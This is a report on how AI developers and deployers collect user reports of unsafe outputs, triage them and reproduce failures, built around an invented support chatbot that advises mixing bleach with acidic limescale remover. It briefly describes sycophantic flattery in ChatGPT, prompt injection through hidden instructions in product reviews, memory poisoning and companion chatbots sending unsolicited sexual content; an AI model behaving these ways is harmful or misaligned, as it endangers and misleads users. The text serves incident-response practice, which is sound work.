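# How AI developers handle unsafe outputs: user reports, failure reviews, and changes to prompts and system limits

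## The parts of an AI product and how they fail

AI products, such as chatbots and agents that act on a computer, sometimes give dangerous advice or do something harmful on a user's behalf. To handle such a failure, the developer has to find out about it, limit the damage, trace the cause, change the product and check that the change worked. Much of this practice comes from the routines that software companies have long used for outages. Some of those routines work poorly for AI products, because the central part of the product is a model that nobody wrote line by line.

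In an invented case, a homeware shop has a support chatbot on its website. A customer writes that bleach hasn't removed a stain in the toilet bowl and asks whether pouring the shop's limescale remover on top would help. The chatbot replies that the two work faster together. Limescale remover is acidic, and mixing acid with bleach releases chlorine gas, which in a small bathroom can put a person in hospital.

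That reply is an unsafe output, meaning an answer, image or action by an AI product that harms someone, could readily do so, or breaks the product's own safety rules. It counts as unsafe even if the customer recognises the danger and ignores it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting forms and proposes a common one, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a safety, security or similar policy to be violated, whether or not anything has happened. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. The chatbot's tendency to recommend the mixture was a flaw from the day the shop switched it on, and a tester could have found it without anyone being hurt. It led to an incident when a customer breathed the gas, or arguably as soon as the reply appeared, if the shop had a rule against advice on mixing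 chemicals.

The shop is the deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users, but another company built the model behind it. A company that builds the model or product is called the developer. Often a third firm buys access to a model and sells shops a ready-made assistant. That firm is also a developer under the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, which applies the term to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, divides developers into makers of general-purpose models and makers of specialised systems. The controls each company holds matter more than its label, because they determine what it can repair.

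### What the product consists of

A model is only one component of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Engineers often call the software around the model a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides a deployed system into model, harness and application, while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four parts: model, harness, tools and environment. A finer division helps in tracing a failure, because different people control the pieces and can change them at very different speeds.

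The trained model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Pre-training runs it through billions or trillions of examples, and post-training then rewards the kind of answer the developer wants. The bleach reply may have come from bad cleaning tips in the pre-training text, or from post-training that favoured agreeable answers over corrections.

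The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of users' sight. The shop's system prompt might call for short, upbeat replies that recommend its own products. These instructions do not mention safety, but they favour an answer like "yes, add our limescale remover" and leave little room for a warning.

A filter may also sit between the model and the customer. It is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. A filter built to catch talk of weapons or self-harm will pass a polite question about a toilet. Making the filter stricter causes the opposite failure, over-blocking, in which it refuses harmless requests, such as a question about which cleaner suits marble.

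Tools let the model do more than write text, such as look up a product, issue a refund or place an order. Permissions determine which of these actions it may take without approval. In Claude's apps, for instance, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". With loose permissions, the shop's chatbot could have added the limescale remover to the basket and sent it out for next-day delivery. Tools also bring in outside text, which may contain a prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a product review, and the model follows them.

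Memory carries facts from one conversation to the next. If a customer once asked for "no lectures", the chatbot may leave out an important warning weeks later. Stored notes can also be wrong or tampered with, and Liu lists such "memory poisoning" among the risks of agents that keep files about their work. User settings, such as the chatbot's personality or how long the model reasons before answering, can also change the reply. The default setting matters most. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, most users stayed on the lower setting even after the company added notices about it.

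The last part is the surrounding code, the ordinary software that assembles the prompt, fetches documents, shortens long conversations and displays the reply. Suppose it keeps only the last few messages of a chat, and the customer mentioned the bleach twelve messages ago. The model then receives a question about limescale remover and toilets with no mention of bleach, and "yes" is a good answer to that question. The customer is in danger even though the model, the prompt and the filter all worked as designed.

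The table below gives rough times for making a change. Finding the cause and testing the repair come on top.

| Part | Who can change it | Rough time for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The developer; a deployer can usually only switch to another model or version | About a day to return to an earlier version; weeks or months to retrain |
| System prompt | Developer and deployer, each for its own instructions | Minutes or hours |
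| Filters | Whichever company runs the filter | Hours to adjust a threshold; weeks to train a new classifier |
| Tools and permissions | The deployer, and users where the product lets them | Minutes to switch a tool off; days to rebuild it |
| Memory | Users can often delete entries; the developer or deployer controls the mechanism | Minutes for an entry; days or weeks for the mechanism |
| User settings | Users; the company sets the defaults | Minutes for a user; hours or days for a new default |
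| Surrounding code | Engineers at the developer or deployer | Hours or days once they have found the fault |

Published cases show both ends of this range. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, the same day it concluded that something was wrong. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version, a rollback that took around 24 hours. By contrast, pre-training a new model takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though developers can update an existing model by further fine-tuning without repeating pre-training.

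A fault that is simple to fix can still affect users for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made answers worse in spring 2026 while the model stayed the same. A line in the system prompt was live for four days, a bug in the surrounding code for fifteen, and a lower default for reasoning effort for about five weeks. All three were simple to undo, but Anthropic took time to notice and identify the problems and, with the default, to decide that users were right to complain.

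### Why these failures differ from software bugs

An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary bug by repeating the user's steps, but if the engineer pastes the customer's question into the shop's chatbot, it may well reply with a correct warning about chlorine. A model writes by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a range of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, under different temperatures and random draws. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help in part or comply was not the same every time. Some answers changed even at temperature zero, where the choice of words should be fixed, although part of this variation came from the model that graded the answers.

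Larsen's models are far smaller than those behind leading products, so the percentages may not transfer, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs as a general weakness. Larsen found that decisions varied most where the boundary of harm was vague, as with copyright, and hardly at all on self-harm. A question about a toilet stain is probably closer to the vague cases, because it contains no alarming word. If the dangerous reply appears once in twenty attempts, someone who checks the report by trying the question five times will see no dangerous reply 77% of the time.

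The cause may also lie outside the code. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay for non-technical readers, argues that reading the code carefully will find the bug in ordinary software but not in AI. It says that bad behaviour in a model mostly comes from the combined effect of large parts of its training data, and that a person would need more than 85,000 years to read one popular dataset. These points are fair, but the essay overstates the difficulty when it treats such causes as practically impossible to trace.

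OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless counterexample. The company's models had started to mention goblins in their metaphors, and staff traced much of this to a reward signal, a score used in training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signal was meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but the metaphors had also spread to answers without that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model was already in training, so the company added a line to the prompt as a stopgap. The effects of a reward for cheerful agreement could spread in the same way, including to answers about bleach.

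Several changes can combine to cause a failure. OpenAI's early assessment was that several adjustments in its sycophantic update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Other failures come from ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes weeks of intermittently poor answers to infrastructure faults. These cases can look alike to users, so investigators should check both the model and the code before settling on a cause.

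Repairs are less dependable too. When a programmer corrects a faulty line and adds a test for it, the bug usually does not return. Developers who retrain a model know only that the behaviour has gone for the prompts they tried. A repair can also cause a regression, where something works worse than it did before the change. The prompt line in Anthropic's spring case was meant to make answers shorter. It passed weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. At the shop, a new instruction never to discuss mixing chemicals would stop the bleach advice, but it might also stop the chatbot from telling someone who has already mixed them to leave the room and get fresh air.

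A crashed server sets off an alarm, but most monitoring software records a fluent, dangerous answer as a successful reply. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 incidents in products with several AI components. Failures that passed every health check took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Most of the 150 incidents came from open-source projects and the rest from a small number of organisations, so these averages are only indicative.

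Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may account for some of the gap, and many of the incidents involved slow or failed service rather than unsafe outputs. Still, a company that learns of its product's faults from customers needs to give them a good way to report those faults.

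### The order of work

The work usually begins with a report from a user, an employee, an outside researcher or a monitor. Staff then confirm what the product produced and which version, settings and route of access were involved, since one model may reach people through many products. Next they limit the harm by switching off a tool, editing the prompt or rolling back, often before anyone knows the cause. Chen and colleagues describe a similar sequence at Microsoft, from detection through triage (the choice of a responsible team) and diagnosis to mitigation. In their data, code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers on call choose whatever restores the service soonest. Once the immediate danger has passed, the company can hold a failure review, which engineers call a postmortem. This is a written inquiry into what happened,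 why, why it was missed and what will change. The company then changes the part or parts at fault and retests for both the original failure and new ones. Finally, it answers for the failure to the people affected and, where the law requires it, to the authorities. The shop could finish its first repair that same evening, with one line that sends every question about combining products to a member of staff, while a retrained model might arrive months later from a developer the shop has never spoken to.

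## Collecting reports from users

Someone who gets a dangerous reply from a chatbot can usually report it in several places. Few users know that their choice affects who reads the report and what that person can do about it.

### The channels and their uses

Users can vote thumbs up or thumbs down with one tap. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features, most often with thumbs. In large numbers, votes can show a developer that answers on some topic got worse after an update. They are a poor way to detect harm, because a vote mostly records whether the user liked the reply. The homeware shop's customer might well give the cheerful answer about limescale remover a thumbs up and then pour the remover on the bleach. Developers may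 also train on votes, as OpenAI did when it made them part of a reward signal for GPT-4o. A harm report is a request to look at one case, and a single credible report of chlorine gas justifies action even if a thousand other customers were satisfied.

A report button inside the product opens a short form about a particular reply, so the company can attach the conversation. Web forms also serve people who are not using the product, such as a parent who finds a worrying chat. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. Coding tools that run in a text window have no button to click, so some accept a typed command. In its postmortem of the 2025 infrastructure faults, Anthropic asked Claude Code users to report problems by typing /bug. Support chat and email suit cases that need follow-up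 questions.

Bounty programmes pay outside researchers for the flaws they find. Skilled readers review the reports, but the programmes accept only a narrow range of flaws. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's programme covers attacks such as prompt injection and the theft of model weights, OpenAI's concentrates on security flaws, and Anthropic's model safety bounty is by invitation only. Harmful content is often out of scope, so a researcher who found the bleach advice might have to report it again on another form.

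Public databases record failures in many companies' AI products. The AI Incident Database collects cases reported in the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. These databases can reveal when the same failure has occurred in several products, but they can't change the products. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes a more active role by helping researchers and affected companies handle a security flaw together before the details become public.

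### Why people pass over the thumbs

Frik and colleagues ran their study with the online marketplace eBay. After the inspection, 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated the feedback tools of three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. The researchers then built a prototype and tested it on 13 American eBay users in video calls of about an hour. Each participant imagined a problem with one of eBay's AI features, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer, and thought aloud while showing how they would report it to the company.

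Participants who imagined a merely unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose the thumbs icons. Some of those who imagined a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, first searched menus for a report option, looked for customer support, or expected to complain to the chatbot itself, which they thought would allow a proper exchange. This happened especially when they assumed that the thumbs icons only recorded a vote and did not open a form, which is how some products work.

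A flag icon next to the thumbs did not solve the problem, because some participants could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A text label helped, and for many participants "Give feedback" was enough to show that they could add details. Frik and colleagues recommend labelled thumbs as the main way to give feedback, with a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu for people who do not think a thumb rating is serious enough.

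Users who find the reporting form may still not see their problem listed. Every product with a multiple-choice list had options for poor quality, such as irrelevance or the wrong tone, but only some had options for harm, bias or offensive content, and these were not always at the top level. Participants took the word "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment or bullying. They also doubted they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law, so the researchers suggest putting "potential" before any legal category.

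The sample was small, and all the participants were aged 36 to 70 and shopped or sold on eBay. eBay funded the work through a grant, employs two of the four researchers and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the two outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests alone. The harms were imaginary, and participants had no real need to hurry. Someone paid $50 for an hour's work has more patience for menus than a parent whose child has just shown them a chat about suicide, so finding the right button is probably harder in real life than it was in the test.

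### One report's path through OpenAI

If the customer had asked ChatGPT about bleach directly, they could have reported the answer by tapping the thumbs-down under the message, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts, according to OpenAI's help page. The option to report harm appears after the user taps the thumbs-down icon, which some of Frik's participants passed over. OpenAI has separate ways to report shared links, adverts and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that other people build). For shared links and GPTs, the steps vary between iPhone, Android and the web.

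The customer could instead fill in OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, where the company asks for a link to the content if one exists. OpenAI asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why in detail and, where possible, name the law, a task that Frik's participants felt unqualified for. It warns that it may be unable to act on a report with too little information. It also says that reports stay confidential and that the sender should get a confirmation message.

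Automated systems and a trained team then review the report, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. In *The UK Online Safety Act*, a page for British users last updated in July 2026, OpenAI says it aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, or longer for complex reports. It follows up only if it needs more information or has more to share. Its general policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, gives no time frame, but OpenAI says there that it will tell people "as appropriate" whether their report led to enforcement. A customer who has heard nothing after three weeks cannot tell whether OpenAI found no violation, is still reviewing the report, or has fixed the problem without telling them.

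Under the same policy, OpenAI can issue warnings, limit accounts, block sharing, remove search results or forum posts, and restrict GPTs. These actions suit content that a person has made or published, but they do little about a dangerous answer that ChatGPT wrote in a private chat, where the only account to restrict belongs to the person who complained. OpenAI comes closest to describing a fix on its help page, which says that its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content and apply filters or other measures to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Reports may well reach the people who change prompts and models, but OpenAI does not describe that step on these pages.

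People can appeal when OpenAI acts against their content or account. In May 2026 they could do so by email or through support. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the Italian edition of the policy, shows that by late July the company had replaced both with a form. Someone who reports a harmful answer and disagrees with the outcome has no equally clear way to appeal. In the May version of the policy, OpenAI also warned that it might act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices". This rule protects reviewers from large numbers of junk reports, but it may also discourage honest users who are unsure whether an answer breaks any rule.

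Users in the European Union have additional channels, some of which the Digital Services Act requires companies to offer. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a form for illegal content, the support chat and a telephone number. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find and act on a different violation from the one the user selected. They close other reports without action because they find no violation.

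The cover letter also explains how the published response times are calculated. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting by the number of reports. If a category had two rare kinds of report that took an hour each and a very common kind that took 200 hours, its published response time would be one hour.

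OpenAI's support channel begins with a virtual assistant, and a person may join if it cannot solve the problem. In *How can I contact support?*, the company suggests including the time and time zone, the steps that led to the problem, screenshots, and, for users of the programming interface (API), the request's identification number. These details are close to what an engineer needs, but users first have to find the channel. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Just trying to help report errors*, a user described an image request that the safety system had blocked. The error message directed people who thought the block was a mistake to the help site, but the user found no form there. Another user explained that the number should be sent through the chat bubble in the corner. The thread shows how a report of over-blocking can get lost, but not how often this happens.

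### What people hear back

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns on online harm, tested OpenAI's web reporting form in September 2025. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin to open a ChatGPT account. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers separately under "Violence and self-harm", then spent two weeks checking the account's inbox for replies.

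The 20 reports received only one reply, after seven days. It did not identify the report it answered, address the harmful content or offer a way to take the matter further. OpenAI now tells people on its form to expect confirmation that their report has arrived. If the company made the same promise in September 2025, it broke that promise for at least 19 of the reports, regardless of whether its reviewers acted on them.

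The test is weaker evidence of whether anyone read the reports. CCDH submitted all 20 on the same day, using one account and one form, and they concerned only two conversations, so reviewers may have treated them as a single case. CCDH also counted replies but did not check whether ChatGPT's answers changed, and a company could fix a fault without replying or reply without fixing it. A real 13-year-old, however, would have had only the company's replies, if any, to judge by.

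The volume of reports is OpenAI's best excuse for not replying to each one individually. OpenAI says an average of 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month in the six months to September 2026. If one in 10,000 of them sent a report each month, staff would have more than 18,000 a month to read from that feature and region alone. They would struggle to write individual replies to that many, but an automatic receipt with a case number costs almost nothing to send.

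Smaller companies can answer complaints personally, but their replies may blame the user or become confrontational. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Some participants had received unsolicited sexual or violent messages, and a few described what happened when they or others complained. One said that a lead developer answered complaints on user forums by suggesting that the user must have prompted the behaviour, and that critical posts disappeared. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator of the companion app Replika, who suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into breaking its rules). A third left the app Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised problems on its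 Discord server.

One participant said that ChatGPT's safety system changed the tone of an emotional conversation, which felt like a punishment. The participant filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and reported hearing nothing back for more than a month. Reporting forms need to let users complain about a safeguard as well as the lack of one.

Eom and colleagues recruited through Reddit groups for committed users, took participants' accounts as given and wrote from an openly critical position. The interviews therefore cannot show how often companies respond this way, and the companies might describe these events differently. The interviews do point to an easy mistake, which is accusing users of steering the chatbot towards a harmful reply. Developers have good reason to investigate whether this happened, because the repair may depend on it, but they can check the log,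 and an accusation ends the conversation with the user. People whose complaints to the company get no result may turn to the press, and in one case a company reportedly acted on an image flaw only after journalists asked about it.

### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues made the widest comparison of reporting systems, covering 12 run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They noted what each system accepts, which details it collects and what happens after a report is made. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers among them used early versions of a new form to report real flaws they had already found.

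The table lists seven of the 12. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reporting programmes for other companies, and MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Form | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty programme | Security flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
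| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security flaws | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Report Content* | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Security flaws in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No | No |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and Anthropic's is the only one of the four company forms that does. Google's form has more required fields than Anthropic's but fewer optional ones. Only Google's and CERT's forms record whether the flaw is already public, which the people who receive reports called critical for deciding what to handle first. Anthropic's and Google's forms are both for security researchers. Google directs reports of harmful content to other channels and accepts reports for only three of its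 four categories of prompt attack. Ordinary users of Claude or Google's AI search summaries are more likely to encounter the feedback forms inside those products.

OpenAI's *Report Content* is the only one of the four company forms that accepts a report simply because an answer is harmful. It covers the fewest kinds of information of all 12 systems and has no arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations. A flaw in one company's model often exists in others too, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who wants to alert every affected company has to fill in a form for each. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

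People who report child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by possessing or sending the evidence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this in its form, although Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

The new form, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an accident never sees questions about attackers. Six fields are required, and the longest path through the form has 30.

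After finishing the report, the reporter can just download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. The file has a standard structure so that the recipients' software can sort it. The system keeps no copy unless the reporter chooses to send one.

The consultation changed many details of the form. Contact information became optional, reporters could enter "unknown" for the model, and the label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. Researchers pointed out that flattery may look trivial in one conversation but serious across millions, so the form has separate ratings for harm to a person and harm to society.

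Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It covers more kinds of information than any of the 12 existing systems, but the team that designed it also wrote the checklist used to compare them. Several recipients have promised to connect their systems, and the benefit of sending one report to many places depends on whether they do. Making it easy to report to many recipients may also send each of them more duplicates, a problem the security researchers raised.

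### A short form and a usable report

Reporters wanted few questions, and the people who receive reports wanted many. Each side has a point. A user who sees 53 fields will probably close the page, while a developer who reads only "your bot gave dangerous advice" has nothing to look up. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms collect the model's name and little else about the product, or leave the rest to a free-text box. To act on a report, a developer needs:

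- The model and its version, including any mode such as extended thinking.
- The access channel, meaning the company's own website, its API or another company's product, which may have its own prompt and filters.
- The user's location, because legal duties differ between countries.
- The conversation, with a time or session number, since asking again may not bring back the same answer.
- The harm: what happened or could happen, to whom, and whether it has happened already.

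The user is the best source for only the last of these. The product usually has the rest on record, so a form inside the product can attach it and ask the user only two or three questions. Most of Frik's participants thought that such context could help, and many already assumed that a thumbs-down would also send their exchange with the AI. Only two mentioned that the company might also collect data they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history, and one was displeased to learn that a record of the session would be sent too. When asked about screenshots, many said they would usually not bother. Attaching context automatically therefore produces better evidence than asking for uploads, provided that the company tells people what it will collect.

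Attaching the conversation to a user's report works less well when two companies share the product. A homeware shop that uses a developer's model, for example, has the conversation but may not know which version of the model wrote the reply, while the developer knows the version but may not keep the chat. The shop should store the request number that comes with each answer so that the developer can find the matching record. A web form has no conversation to attach, so the extra questions are worth asking there, and the form should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

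Making details optional loses some information, so one of Frik's participants suggested making the categories compulsory. The researchers advise against this because someone who believes an explanation is necessary may leave without sending even the vote.

### A specimen form and reply

The form below is for the shop's chatbot. Customers can open it from the thumbs-down labeled "Share feedback" under each reply or from "Report a problem" in the menu.

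| On the form | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Has anyone been hurt, or is anyone in danger now?" Yes, no or not sure. This is the only compulsory question, and "yes" brings up emergency numbers. | FLARE-AI also asks early about harm, to separate incidents from other flaws. Its testers found the phrase "real-world" incident ambiguous. |
| "Does this involve sexual material about a child?" "Yes" stops the form and names the authority to contact. | Sending the evidence to the shop could itself be illegal. |
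| "What was wrong? Choose all that apply." Dangerous advice; encourages self-harm or violence; offensive or biased; sexual content I did not ask for; possible legal, copyright or privacy problem; refused a harmless request; other. | Frik and colleagues advise six to eight plain options with "other" last. Companion users reported unwanted sexual content, and the forum user had nowhere obvious to report a mistaken block. |
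| "Would you like to tell us more? (optional)", with a box of several lines. | Frik's participants found small boxes uninviting, and a fixed list cannot foresee every failure. |
| "We will attach this conversation, the time, the chatbot's version, the app you used and your country. See what we send." | Developers need these details, users seldom have them, and few expect the company to collect them. |
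| "Have you posted this publicly or reported it elsewhere? (optional)" | Recipients need this to set priorities, and only two of the 12 systems record whether a flaw is public. |
| "Email (optional), so that we can tell you what we did." | Only three of the 12 systems take anonymous reports. Without an address, though, the shop cannot ask a question or send an answer. |

A customer who leaves an address receives this message within a minute:

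> Thank you for telling us. Your report is number 4127, about the chatbot's reply on limescale remover at 18:42 on 3 March. If you have breathed in fumes, move into fresh air and call the emergency number. A member of staff will read your report by the end of tomorrow. We will write again by 17 March to say what we found and whether we have changed anything. To add something, or to disagree with our decision, reply to this message.

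Several of Frik's participants took a thank-you note as a sign that the company would treat their feedback seriously. The message includes the number and the subject because CCDH got one reply to its 20 reports and could not tell which report it answered. The final date allows 10 business days, which is OpenAI's target in Britain. The first reading comes sooner because someone may be about to mix the chemicals again. A shop that cannot meet these dates should give later ones. The shop promises to write even if nothing has changed, so the customer doesn't have to guess what silence means. The last sentence offers the recourse that CCDH found missing. The shop doesn't ask what the customer did to provoke the answer, since it already has the conversation.

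## Confirming a report and limiting the harm

Report number 4127, about the limescale remover, has reached a member of the shop's staff. That person has to find out whether the chatbot gives this advice, and how often, while making sure that nobody else gets it tonight. A post on Microsoft's security blog advises teams to prioritize stopping ongoing harm and to investigate at the same time. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investor in technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before launch, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks.

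### Ranking reports

A team with many reports can choose which to handle first by how bad the harm is or could be, how many people are exposed, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the harm is continuing.

Severity depends heavily on the subject and the person asking. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* gives the example of inaccurate medical guidance, which is far more serious than an equally inaccurate answer to a trivia question. Counting the people harmed is easier but can mislead. The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics wrote for public agencies, rates an incident as critical if it exposes the personal information of 100 or more people to an unauthorised AI system, high if it exposes that of 10 to 99 people, and medium if it exposes that of fewer.

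That scale suits leaked records, but it would give the lowest rating to an incident in which one customer inhaled chlorine. The template therefore has a separate rule that rates as critical any badly inaccurate automated decision about benefits, rights or safety, however few people it affects. People could still disagree about which level applies. In one of ODGA's worked examples, a fraud detector wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications and delays them. ODGA ranks this one level below critical, although it seems to meet the description of a critical incident.

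Harmful outputs usually reach more people than report them. Microsoft warns on its blog that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first one. The shop can estimate how many customers are affected by multiplying the number of questions about stubborn stains by the share that get the dangerous answer. If customers ask 2,000 such questions a week and one answer in 100 is dangerous, about 20 customers a week get the dangerous advice, though perhaps only one will report it.

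A team can wait longer for better evidence when the harm can be reversed. For example, a shop can correct a mistaken refund the following week, but it cannot undo an injury. The team also has more time if the harm has already stopped than if the chatbot is still answering questions.

The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) also covers near harm, where an AI system could easily have hurt someone but an unrelated circumstance prevented it. For example, the customer might have gone to pour the limescale remover and found the bottle empty. The next customer may have a full bottle, so the shop should rank that report almost as high as a report of an injury.

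An incident's overall severity should reflect its worst impact. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) that teams score an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact and use the highest score as the overall severity. An incident that scores 4 for its effect on data and 1 or 2 on everything else is therefore rated critical, whereas averaging the scores would make it look minor.

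The table below shows an example severity scale. Its levels and response times come from Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*. The roles in charge come from San José's plan, which has three levels while Microsoft's has four, so the match is approximate. The shop's cases are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Respond within | Who decides | Case at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
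| P0, critical | The system has caused harm or is causing it now | 1 hour | Top management, the chief information officer and the response team | A customer has breathed in fumes after following the chatbot's advice |
| P1, high | A safeguard has failed and harm could follow | 4 hours | The chief information officer and the response team | A tester hides instructions in a product review and the chatbot obeys them |
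| P2, medium | The system behaves oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | The response team and the system's owner | The chatbot keeps looking up products that nobody mentioned |
| P3, low | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | 1 week | The response team and the system's owner | A rule names a product that the shop no longer sells |

Microsoft allows 15 minutes to choose an incident's level. In its example for a critical incident, OWASP gives a team 15 minutes to start containing the harm, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Four hours may be enough to fix a faulty prompt, but not a fault that requires retraining the model.

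For a high-risk incident, San José's management team includes 11 offices and groups, among them human resources and elected officials. They may all be useful over the following week, but a group that large is unlikely to agree within an hour. One person therefore needs the authority to stop the product without waiting for the others, and night-shift staff need to know whom to call. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes an incident commander accountable for both declaring an incident and taking a model offline. ODGA allows the system's owner to stop it, and OWASP leaves the choice between rollback and shutdown to a "model governance lead".

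Arguments about the correct level also waste time. *Severity Levels*, by the alerting software company PagerDuty, tells staff who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher and discuss it after the incident. But people who are woken every night for trivial faults will stop hurrying. If an alarm was unnecessary, staff should therefore use the later discussion to lower the level for similar reports.

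### Reproducing the failure

Staff should save the evidence before they change anything, because a new prompt may replace the one that caused the failure. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the system prompt, the user's prompts, any other parameters and the raw output. If copying would take hours while people are in danger, staff should contain the harm first and save what they can. Good logging before the incident avoids most of the conflict between saving evidence and acting quickly.

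The shop then sets up a private copy of the chatbot as it was at 18:42 on 3 March. It selects the exact model version, because a general name such as "latest" may now refer to a newer one. It restores that evening's system prompt, the customer's memory entries, and settings such as temperature. It also supplies the same documents and tool results, and sends the conversation as the surrounding code passed it to the model, which may be shorter than the one the customer saw. Any tools in the copy should be dummies, because testing the real ordering function could send a customer goods they didn't order.

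Next, staff run the prompt many times, each time in a new session. They judge each answer by a criterion written beforehand, such as whether it recommends or permits combining the two products.

The number of runs needed depends on how often the failure occurs. Suppose each run has a probability p of producing the dangerous reply. One run then has a probability of 1 − p of being safe, and n independent runs have a probability of (1 − p)^n of all being safe. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

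**1 − (1 − p)^n**

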